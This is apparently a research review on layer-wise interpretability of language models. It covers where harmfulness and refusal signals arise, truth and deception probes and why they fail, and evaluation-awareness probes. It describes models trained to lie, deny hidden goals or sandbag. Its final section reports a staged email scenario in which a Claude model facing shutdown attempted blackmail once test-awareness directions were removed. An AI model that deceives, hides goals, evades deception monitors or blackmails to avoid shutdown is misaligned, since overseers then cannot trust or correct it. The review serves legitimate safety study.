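Later experiments support both sides. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that steering vectors computed from English text worked better than ones computed in the language the model was reading and writing. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched states between translation prompts and could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other. Averaging a concept's states across several languages also improved translation. That improvement is hard to explain if the state simply represents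 an English word, although averaging also removes noise.

Facts may be only partly shared between languages. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2025) traced multilingual recall layer by layer. According to Scott and colleagues' summary, they found that one stage of recall transfers across languages and the other is tied to a particular language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude showed that a model can also represent which language a text is in separately from what it uses to write in that language. Together, these results fit a shared concept space with a bias towards English better than they fit internal translation.

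### The same rule in different words

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used patterns of repetition to test whether a model represents a rule separately from the words that fit it. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA but share no words. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other.

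In Qwen3 8B, the probe's accuracy and the CKA similarity between the two vocabularies' representations both rose in the middle layers. Over roughly the same range, intrinsic dimension fell, and a second probe became worse at identifying the last word of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about tokens into rules. They report the same broad pattern in four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

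The rule probe is the best part of this evidence, because it can't rely on word identity in the other vocabulary. Its six patterns form three pairs, and the two patterns in each pair begin with the same three letters, as AABA and AABB do. A probe that used only the three words of the unfinished example could therefore get 50% right, so only accuracy above 50% would show that the layer's output reflects the two complete examples.

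The other measures are harder to interpret:

- Both probes used only what each layer adds to the residual stream. Low accuracy for the last word shows that the middle layers don't write it again, but it may still be in the stream.
- The CKA test mixed patterns of three and four words, so part of the similarity could come from length.
- The researchers measured intrinsic dimension while the model solved school maths problems, so the fall may have nothing to do with repetition rules. On ordinary text, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a peak in dimension at the depth where they locate abstraction.

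Zhang and colleagues also scored each attention head by how its output varied with that of other heads while a model solved maths problems. High-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads first lowered maths accuracy the most, removing random heads lowered it less, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first lowered it the least. This shows that the high-scoring heads matter for maths, but not that they compute the repetition rules.

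### Abstraction doesn't always rise steadily

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) compared several levels of abstraction within one model by training probes on short texts such as "An apple" (is it edible?), "A church and organ" (are they related?) and "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" (is the analogy valid?). In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, properties of single objects were most readable in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15.

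Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, departed from this simple progression, with the readability of both relations and analogies peaking around layers 12 to 16, declining, and peaking again around layers 25 to 33. The double peak appeared in all four experiments of this kind, so it's unlikely to be chance. Bogdan suggests that large models may run two hierarchies, one for nearby text and one for the wider context, but he calls this speculation. The 70B model was also post-trained to follow instructions, so its difference from the 3B model may not come from size alone.

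When Bogdan probed only the attention outputs, the 70B model's accuracy also zigzagged between adjacent layers, mainly from layer 40 to layer 70. A fall tended to follow a rise, with an average correlation of −0.33 between successive changes and almost no correlation between changes further apart. Random noise would produce a similar pattern, because a layer that scores high by luck usually precedes one that scores lower. Pure noise gives a correlation of −0.5 between successive changes and zero between changes further apart.

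The same layers tended to be high or low in different experiments, which is better evidence for a real effect. The average correlation between experiments was 0.31 in the 70B model and 0.06 in the 3B model. This suggests that neighbouring attention layers in the large model add different information. It doesn't show that the residual stream switches between concrete and abstract content, because the stream keeps what earlier layers added.

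### How far the middle range holds

Converted to relative depth, the main results are:

| Content | Model | Position | Method | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece word | Llama 2 7B | Last piece | Patching | About 6% |
| Subject of a fact | GPT-2 XL | Last subject token | Causal tracing | 31% |
| Property of one object | Llama 3.2 3B | The object | Probe | 7% to 25% |
| Relation between two objects | Llama 3.2 3B | Second object | Probe | 29% to 43% |
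| Four-part analogy | Llama 3.2 3B | Last object | Probe | 36% to 54% |
| Relations and analogies | Llama 3.3 70B | Last relevant object | Probe | 15% to 20% and 31% to 41% |

In both tracing and probing experiments, content that goes beyond a single word appears to emerge at roughly 30% to 55% of the model's depth, though the first peak in the 70B model falls outside this range. Probes for abstract rules also do best in the middle layers.

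The range also depends on which position in the text a researcher probes. Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the short texts and probed the last word of the filler. The probes still recovered the properties and relations from the first sentence, but in deeper layers than before. Even a single object's property then appeared late, so a late peak doesn't necessarily mean the content is abstract.

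Broad topics can be easiest to separate in the final layers. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models abstracts from six scientific fields and tested how well a linear boundary separated each pair of fields. In most of the models, separation improved towards the final layers. The text probes of Odonnat and colleagues worked best in earlier layers, but those probes had to classify new texts after training on only a few examples, while Saglam and colleagues looked for a boundary that separated thousands of abstracts they already had.

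The Gemma 2 models were an exception, with separation rising and falling from layer to layer. Gemma 2 alternates between attention over the whole text and attention over a limited window, and Saglam and colleagues suspect this causes the pattern. This alternation can't explain the zigzag in Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't use it.

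## Where harmfulness and refusal emerge

To decline a harmful request, a chat model has to detect that the request is harmful and prepare a reply that begins with something like "Sorry". Many studies measure one and report the other, because the two usually occur together. One occurs without the other when the model makes a mistake, such as refusing a harmless request to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

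### Two positions, two signals

Earlier work found that refusal in chat models depends on a low-dimensional direction in the hidden states. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether that direction also represents harmfulness. They recorded the hidden states of the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the template that follows it. Both positions can attend to the whole message.

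At each layer they averaged the states of harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. These two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so comparing them can't separate the two. The informative cases are the mistakes. For each one, Zhao and colleagues computed

s = cos(h, average refused harmful) − cos(h, average answered harmless)

which is positive if the state h is closer to the refused harmful requests. On average, the mistakes fell on opposite sides at the two positions:

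| Mistake | Closer to, at the end of the message | Closer to, at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

So the state mainly reflects harmfulness at the end of the message and the coming reply at the end of the template. The harmfulness pattern held across the layers of all three models. The reply pattern appeared from the early layers onward in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in the later layers of Llama 2, perhaps because Llama 2 is a weaker model. In those layers, a probe for harmfulness at the last template token may therefore be measuring refusal instead.

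Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction from each position and added it to the states of harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals when added at layer 9 (94% of requests), and the refusal direction caused the most at layer 11 (100%). The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did.

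In a further test, the model was asked whether a request could cause harm and had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, because a direction that makes words like "No" more likely could hide such a change.

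### How to look for safety layers

The best-known claim about depth comes from Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. (An *aligned* model here is one trained to refuse harmful requests.) Their method uses the fact that the template ends with the same token for every prompt, so any difference between the states there must come from the context:

1. Insert 100 normal and 100 malicious questions into the template, and save the state at the last position after every layer.
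2. Draw 500 random pairs of normal questions and 500 pairs of one normal and one malicious question. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair at every layer.
3. Plot the two average curves and find the layers where they separate.

In all four chat models tested, the curves were nearly the same in the first few layers and separated in the middle layers, and then the gap levelled off. The pretrained versions of three of these models showed no noticeable gap. The fourth, Phi-3 mini, has no public pretrained version. Li, Yao and colleagues concluded that safety training had created the layers that recognise malicious questions.

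To find the borders more precisely, they multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a number slightly above 1. They then counted how many of 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs the model refused, and looked for the range that gave the highest count. Llama 2 7B refused 169 without any change. With a factor of 1.15, the search for the lower border gave these counts:

| Layers scaled | 8–14 | 7–14 | 6–14 | 5–14 | 4–14 |
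|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 263 | 268 | 297 | 189 | 202 |

They therefore placed the safety layers of Llama 2 7B at layers 6 to 14. In Phi-3 mini, which already refused many of these questions, a search in the opposite direction gave layers 11 to 15. Both models have 32 layers, so the ranges run from roughly 19% to 44% of the depth in Llama 2 7B and roughly 34% to 47% in Phi-3 mini.

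The drop at layer 5 casts doubt on a sharp lower border. Li, Yao and colleagues attribute it to dilution, arguing that including an unrelated layer reduces the share of safety weights among those scaled. But scaling layer 5 doesn't undo the scaling of layers 6 to 14, so if layer 5 were irrelevant, the count should have stayed near 297. The fall of 108 suggests that layer 5 also affects refusal, in the opposite direction. The upper border is also unclear, since ranges starting at layer 9 and ending at 13, 14 and 15 gave 227, 237 and 218 refusals.

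The better evidence comes from freezing the chosen layers during further training on ordinary, harmless data. The share of harmful questions that the models answered then rose by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 25.5 points when all the weights could change. Freezing other contiguous ranges of layers didn't preserve refusal. The chosen layers therefore probably matter for refusal, even if their exact borders are uncertain.

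In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried the method for finding those borders on the same four models and could not identify the safety layers in any of them. They also tested methods that select individual weights or neurons, using ten different sets of harmful questions. In Llama 2 7B, 62% of the neurons selected with at least one set were selected with all ten. After they removed the neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests, the overlap fell to 16%. The published layer ranges are therefore best treated as early estimates.

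### What else could open the gap

A gap between the curves can arise from any average difference between the two sets of questions. Scale every state to length 1, and let μ(N) and μ(M) be the averages for normal and malicious questions at some layer. The expected similarity is μ(N)·μ(N) for two normal questions and μ(N)·μ(M) for a mixed pair, so

gap = μ(N)·(μ(N) − μ(M))

The formula picks up any average difference between the two sets of questions, so the averages can also separate if the malicious questions are shorter, more often begin with a command or more often concern computers. The shared template doesn't prevent this, because attention still brings in the question's topic and wording. One control would be to draw the same curves for two harmless topics, such as cooking and programming. If that gap opened at the same layer, we could infer little about safety from where the original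 gap opens. Another control would use harmful and harmless questions with nearly the same words.

The layer where the gap seems to open can also be misleading. Suppose each state has a component of 10 that all questions share, a component of length 3 that is unique to the question, and a harmfulness component of −a for normal questions and +a for malicious ones. If a grows by 1 at each layer, the similarities are:

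| a | Normal–normal | Normal–malicious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.924 | 0.771 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.672 | 0.256 |

A probe could separate the classes perfectly in every row. The gap is barely visible in the first row because it grows roughly with the square of a. A plot of this model would make recognition appear to start at the second or third layer, although the harmfulness component grew steadily from the first.

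There is also direct evidence that wording affects harmfulness probes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested such probes on safe questions with alarming words, like the one about a Python process, and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the questions. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well on familiar data and much worse on new data. The first layer has processed very little context, so its probe's success on familiar data probably comes from vocabulary and phrasing. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the words that most activated the probes included "say", "top" and "stopped", which is weaker evidence of the same effect.

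In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained probes at every layer to distinguish 100 malicious requests from 100 ordinary ones, and accuracy was high across the layers. When applied to 100 harmless requests of a kind that models often refuse, the probes classified them much like the malicious ones. In Llama 3 8B, the logit lens gave words such as "sure" and "glad" for ordinary requests, "sorry" and "unfortunately" for malicious ones, and a mixture for the often-refused ones.

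The token position suggests that this result reflects the model's coming refusal, although it looks like another case of probes reacting to alarming words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues read the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that states follow the coming reply. A harmless request that the model is about to refuse should therefore resemble a malicious one there. At the end of the user's message, Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests were closer to harmless ones, even though many contained alarming words. So wording can't fully explain the signal at that position.

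*RAS* (2026) compared five sets of prompts on a Llama model and found a similar pattern in each. The alignment between unsafe prompts and the refusal direction rose from the early to the middle layers and stayed high afterwards. A quirk of one prompt set is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but all five sets could share the same differences in wording.

### Harmfulness from layer to layer

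In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) followed individual prompts through the layers instead of comparing pairs. At each layer, they fitted the direction that best separates harmful from safe prompts relative to the variation within each group, then measured the cosine between this direction and the last token's state.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the result for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers, and reached 0.4 or more near the end. For harmless prompts, it stayed flat or fluctuated. The researchers report the same pattern in Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B.

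The measured onset depended on the type of harm. It was around layer 7 for prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards and around layer 19 for social stereotypes. The measured value rose on 83% of layer-to-layer steps for the safeguard prompts and 58% for the stereotype prompts. A random sequence would rise on about half its steps, so a steady build-up describes the stereotype prompts poorly. Harmfulness may not emerge at a single depth, because the category includes very different kinds of content.

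The information can be present in the early layers even when the cosine there is near zero, because the cosine is small whenever the difference between harmful and safe prompts is small compared with the whole state. Mohammad and Bayazıt's baseline, a linear classifier on Llama's embedding layer, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.0 across eight benchmarks. Their classifier, which uses the whole trajectory, scored 86.3. Most of what it detects is therefore readable before the first layer, presumably from the words. They also argue formally that harmful trajectories should rise, but they assume that the projection increases with depth.

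### What attention and MLPs add

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, separated recognition from refusal by component as well as by depth. They studied 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For recognition, they trained probes on what each attention or MLP step adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they used a version of the logit lens to compare words that begin refusals with words that begin compliant answers:

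score(h) = log Σ exp(refusal logits) − log Σ exp(compliance logits)

A step's contribution is the score after it minus the score before it. Its *refusal writing* is its average contribution on harmful prompts minus its average contribution on harmless ones. If an MLP step raises the score by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, its refusal writing is 2. If it raises both by 3, its refusal writing is 0, because it doesn't respond selectively to harm.

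In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to read from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, especially in the early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, mainly in those layers, while adding the MLP output made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation. This fits the architecture, since attention has to move the content of the request to the last position before an MLP there can use it.

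Refusal showed the opposite division. In every post-trained model, the MLPs contributed more refusal writing in total than attention did. Comparing the base and post-trained models shows what changed:

| Measure | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MLP writing towards refusal words, relative to control words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| The same for attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Negative MLP writing as a share of positive | 78% | 32% |
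| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

A ratio of 1 in the first two rows would mean no preference for refusal words over the controls. Total refusal writing by MLPs increased in all 18 pairs, and by attention in 12. Probes did not get systematically better at reading harmfulness.

This last result conflicts with the conclusion Li, Yao and colleagues drew from their pretrained models. A base model may distinguish malicious questions even without a similarity gap, because a probe can easily read a small difference that barely affects cosine similarity. Safety training seems mainly to connect information already in the base model to a new response.

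Interventions support the link between the two components. When Weng and colleagues changed earlier attention outputs, the final refusal score shifted. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed substantially more of this shift than restoring the later attention outputs did.

They also followed six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. MLP refusal writing was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first token of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that point was 13.9. Refusal therefore depends on the position in the text as well as the layer, and a measurement taken during the reasoning would miss most of it. In some papers, "shallow" safety alignment means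 alignment concentrated in the first few output tokens, not the first few layers.

The depth figures need more caution than the comparison of components. The researchers measured base models at the last input token and post-trained models in a chat template, at the start of the answer. When they gave six pairs of base and post-trained models the same input and measured at the same position, the MLPs still wrote refusal more strongly after post-training, but the depth profile varied between models. The logit lens also favours late layers. If an MLP at layer 10 wrote a refusal signal in a format the lens can't decode, the signal would count towards the later layer that turned it into "sorry".

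### Copying weights from an aligned model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which weights transfer refusal from one model to another, without using the logit lens. They copied selected weights from an aligned model into an unaligned one with the same architecture. They did this for two pairs of models, one based on a 28-layer Qwen model and the other on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They then counted refusals on three benchmarks, each with 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered.

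| Weights copied | Refusals, Qwen pair | Refusals, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights on every benchmark. This agrees with the division Weng and colleagues found, but MLPs also have more weights to copy, about four times as many as attention in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

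Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that restored the most refusals. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) came first in all of them. This agreement is notable, but the searches cover only two pairs of models. The researchers call this block "mid-network", but it lies at about 30% to 40% of the depth. In the Llama pair, copying all the weights of the middle five layers restored no refusals.

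In five of the six searches, adding another aligned block sometimes reduced the number of refusals, so a block's contribution depends on which others are already in place. Layers 8 to 11 are the best block to copy alone, but this doesn't show that the aligned model stores refusal there.

These layers come much earlier than the last quarter, where Weng and colleagues found most of the refusal writing. The two results come from different models, but both could hold in the same model if layers 8 to 11 produce an early signal that later layers convert into words. One could test this by copying only those four MLPs and measuring refusal writing in the hybrid. If the late MLPs began to write refusals with their weights unchanged, the signal would have to come from the copied block.

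### Safety concerns before the reply

Post-training can also change when in a conversation a safety assessment becomes readable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the J-lens, which reads words from intermediate states, to a Claude model and its base version. In one prompt, the user mentions taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and says that "all my pain is gone".

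At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the lens showed these words at 58% of the depth:

| Model | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |
| Base | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

The two prompts share a topic and differ only in the dose, so alarming vocabulary can't explain the change in the readout. This comparison is much better controlled than one between ordinary questions and openly malicious ones. However, it involves danger to the user rather than a request the model should refuse, so it is evidence about recognising a hazard.

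The researchers looked for the same pattern in small sets of prompts. In one set, users described a hazardous situation without mentioning the danger. In another, with nine prompts, users mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. The base and post-trained models gave similar replies, but words related to the reply often appeared in the lens while the post-trained model was still processing the user's message, whereas in the base model they tended not to appear until its own turn.

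This may be compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is already readable in base models, because a probe can use any direction that separates the prompts, while the J-lens shows only content in a form that the model tends to put into words. The base model may represent the size of the dose, and even that it is unusual, without representing either as a warning. A probe trained on many safe and dangerous doses, and applied to both models at the same word, would show whether post-training adds the assessment that a dose is dangerous or only makes it available as a word.

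## Where signs of truth, deception and test awareness emerge

A chat model playing a flat-earther may write "The Earth is flat", which is false but doesn't mislead a user who set up the role-play. A model can also mislead someone with true statements that leave out what matters. It can do either while its hidden states encode that the situation is a test. Researchers have trained probes for truth, deception and test awareness, but the training texts often vary more than one property at once, so a probe meant to detect one property may find the layer where another emerges.

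### True and false statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in hidden states using short statements such as "The city of Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan" (true) and "The city of Bishkek is in Germany" (false). They subtracted the average state of the false statements from the average state of the true ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

A new statement's score is the dot product of w and its hidden state. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) summarises the results as showing that the separation between true and false statements emerges in the early-middle layers, comes later for statements with a more complex structure, and is clearer in larger models. Adding w to the hidden states shifted the model's true-or-false judgements more than adding a direction from logistic regression did.

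The token position matters as well. The last word, "Germany", decides whether the statement is true, but the state at that word may mostly reflect which word it is, so Marks and Tegmark used a position just after it. Bajwa and Poesio saw a similar effect with sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. Their sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in the final content word. Probes on the last token were among the best on new examples, with an AUROC of up to 0.879, while probes that averaged over the reply did worst. (An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and one near 0 means a reversed ranking.)

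A related signal can appear very early. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) probed for whether a model can recall a fact correctly, which is a property of the model rather than of a statement. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, probe accuracy levelled off around layer 5 and peaked at about 82%, against a baseline of 50%. In Pythia 12B, it rose more slowly and ended lower, despite a higher baseline of 69%.

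A truth probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn to detect whether a city and a country belong together. It would then misjudge "Bishkek is not in Germany", which is true although the two don't match. Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes did fail on negations. Adding negated statements to the training set helps only at layers where the model has already combined the match with the "not", because a linear probe can't compute the XOR of the two.

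Probes can also fail to distinguish what is true from what someone believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. A probe trained on plain true and false statements, including negated ones, separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.621. Putting its training statements in a chat format raised the AUROC to 0.791.

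Both probes did far worse when the correct answer broke an instruction. The instruction was to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The AUROCs were 0.070 and 0.105, so the probes nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as truer. Chat models learn both to be honest and to follow instructions, so truth and compliance usually go together, and ordinary training statements don't separate them.

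### Deception probes

Researchers often compare later work with the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained on Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. The main training set consists of pairs in which the model is told to be honest in one half and dishonest in the other, and the reply in both is the same true fact. The probes use the reply without its last few tokens, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Because the words are the same in both halves, any difference between the model's internal states comes from the prompt. The team intended this difference to represent the model's intent to finish the sentence deceptively.

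The probe used layer 22 of 80, or 28% of the depth. Its AUROC was 0.964 on a set of role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

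A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 2% of honest replies score above every deceptive one and the other 98% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest replies catches no deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 and detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The hidden states came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Gemini had written. The probe could therefore only have detected signs of deception in the text, not an intention to deceive in Gemini.

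Bajwa and Poesio repeated the paired design on Llama 3.1 8B with 306 facts and tested every layer. Cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20, or 34% to 63% of the depth. They picked layer 12 because it was the earliest with a perfect score, but the other layers in that range scored about the same.

The probes' success on new data depended on how closely the data resembled the training pairs. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on a set in which the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the situation in the prompt made one deceptive. On the role-plays from Apollo, where the prompt is the same and the answers differ, the best score was 0.706. The smaller model may explain part of the gap with Apollo's 0.964. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained on the role-plays, at layer 15 of the same 8B model,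 and tested on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The AUROC was 0.606, or 0.662 after a search for directions that transfer better.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

In the Apollo pairs, the assistant hasn't lied yet when the probe takes its reading. What differs is an earlier prompt with a word such as "dishonest" in it, and attention can carry information about that word to every later position. A probe that detects only the instruction will look like a lie detector whenever the model obeys. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how often such a probe would agree with the label "the model lied", if half the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception:

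agreement = ½ × [(1 − d(honest)) + d(deceptive)]

Here d is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. If the model never lies under the first and always lies under the second, agreement is 100%. With rates of 10% and 60%, agreement is ½ × (0.9 + 0.6), or 75%, even though the probe detects no lies. The same study inserted replies that made no claim about the value in question and so could not be lies, and probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

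*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance, while the training data explained 2.5%. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes capture intent rather than subject matter, but probes that captured the wording of the system prompt would give much the same result.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this on false answers that models gave in character. They used 15 roles, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with about 100 questions each. At first, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed the role's prompt, so the prompt alone gave away the label. They then put both answers after the role's prompt. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

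| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
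| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The new probe's training data includes questions where answering truthfully means disobeying the prompt, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the role-plays is better evidence. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for compliance, character belief and likelihood almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

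Steering results also suggest that recognising deception differs from committing it. Bajwa and Poesio added their deception direction to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. This changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether an assistant in a transcript was being deceptive, most strongly on transcripts like the training pairs. On new scenarios, it had little effect on how deceptive the model's own replies were, as rated by another model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar split between detecting deception and controlling it.

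### Models trained to lie

A stricter test needs a model that lies without being told to in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One of them reasons that the user is female and chooses French word endings to match, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning is evidence that the denial contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. There is no such evidence for many earlier models of this kind, so they may only have learned to repeat a false sentence.

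The detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had asked the models to lie. On models trained to lie, the Apollo probe and an older method based on output probabilities fell to about 0.5, which is chance, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.65.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) got much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. They trained larger probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to treat as false. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at maths. A simple baseline, the model's probability of admitting the lie when asked, had about the same median AUROC as the probes.

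Their best check that the probe isn't just detecting a topic uses two models that deny having the same hidden goal, when only one of them has it. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It might still be responding to a goal being familiar from training, but another result makes that less likely. One model had learned to promote a fictional company to business customers and to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of its denials to free users. These probes combine six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, so they can't show where the signal emerges.

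### Test-like prompts

Test-awareness probes are usually trained on prompts that present the same task either as an evaluation or as ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built a probe direction from each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in total, and kept the best one per dataset. In one of its prompt pairs, the user asks whether the model is aware of being in an evaluation, and the two prompts differ only in whether the answer is "(A)" for yes or "(B)" for no. To check for shortcuts, the paper compared the probes with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied nearly the same method to more models.

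The depths vary between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts and found that probes on the last token peaked between the middle and final layers in five of six models. In Nemotron3-49B, the probes separated the two framings only in the first few layers and were near chance after that. An early signal that disappears could come from wording that later layers don't retain at that position.

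Directions like these may also fail to predict what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to predict when a model would output a marker used as a sign of test awareness. The best probe, which used the position just before the model's written reasoning began, had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Four directions from contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these directions reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have made it look successful.

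### "Fake" at intermediate layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario. The model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Later it showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice.

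The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", between 38% and 92% of the model's depth. The model called the scenario a test in its reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The drop in mentions of a test follows partly from the method, because J-lens directions are the ones that make a model say those words. The rise in blackmail is better evidence that the representations affect behaviour, but the comparison was with unaltered runs, and removing 28 unrelated directions might also impair the model. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, does not mention this.

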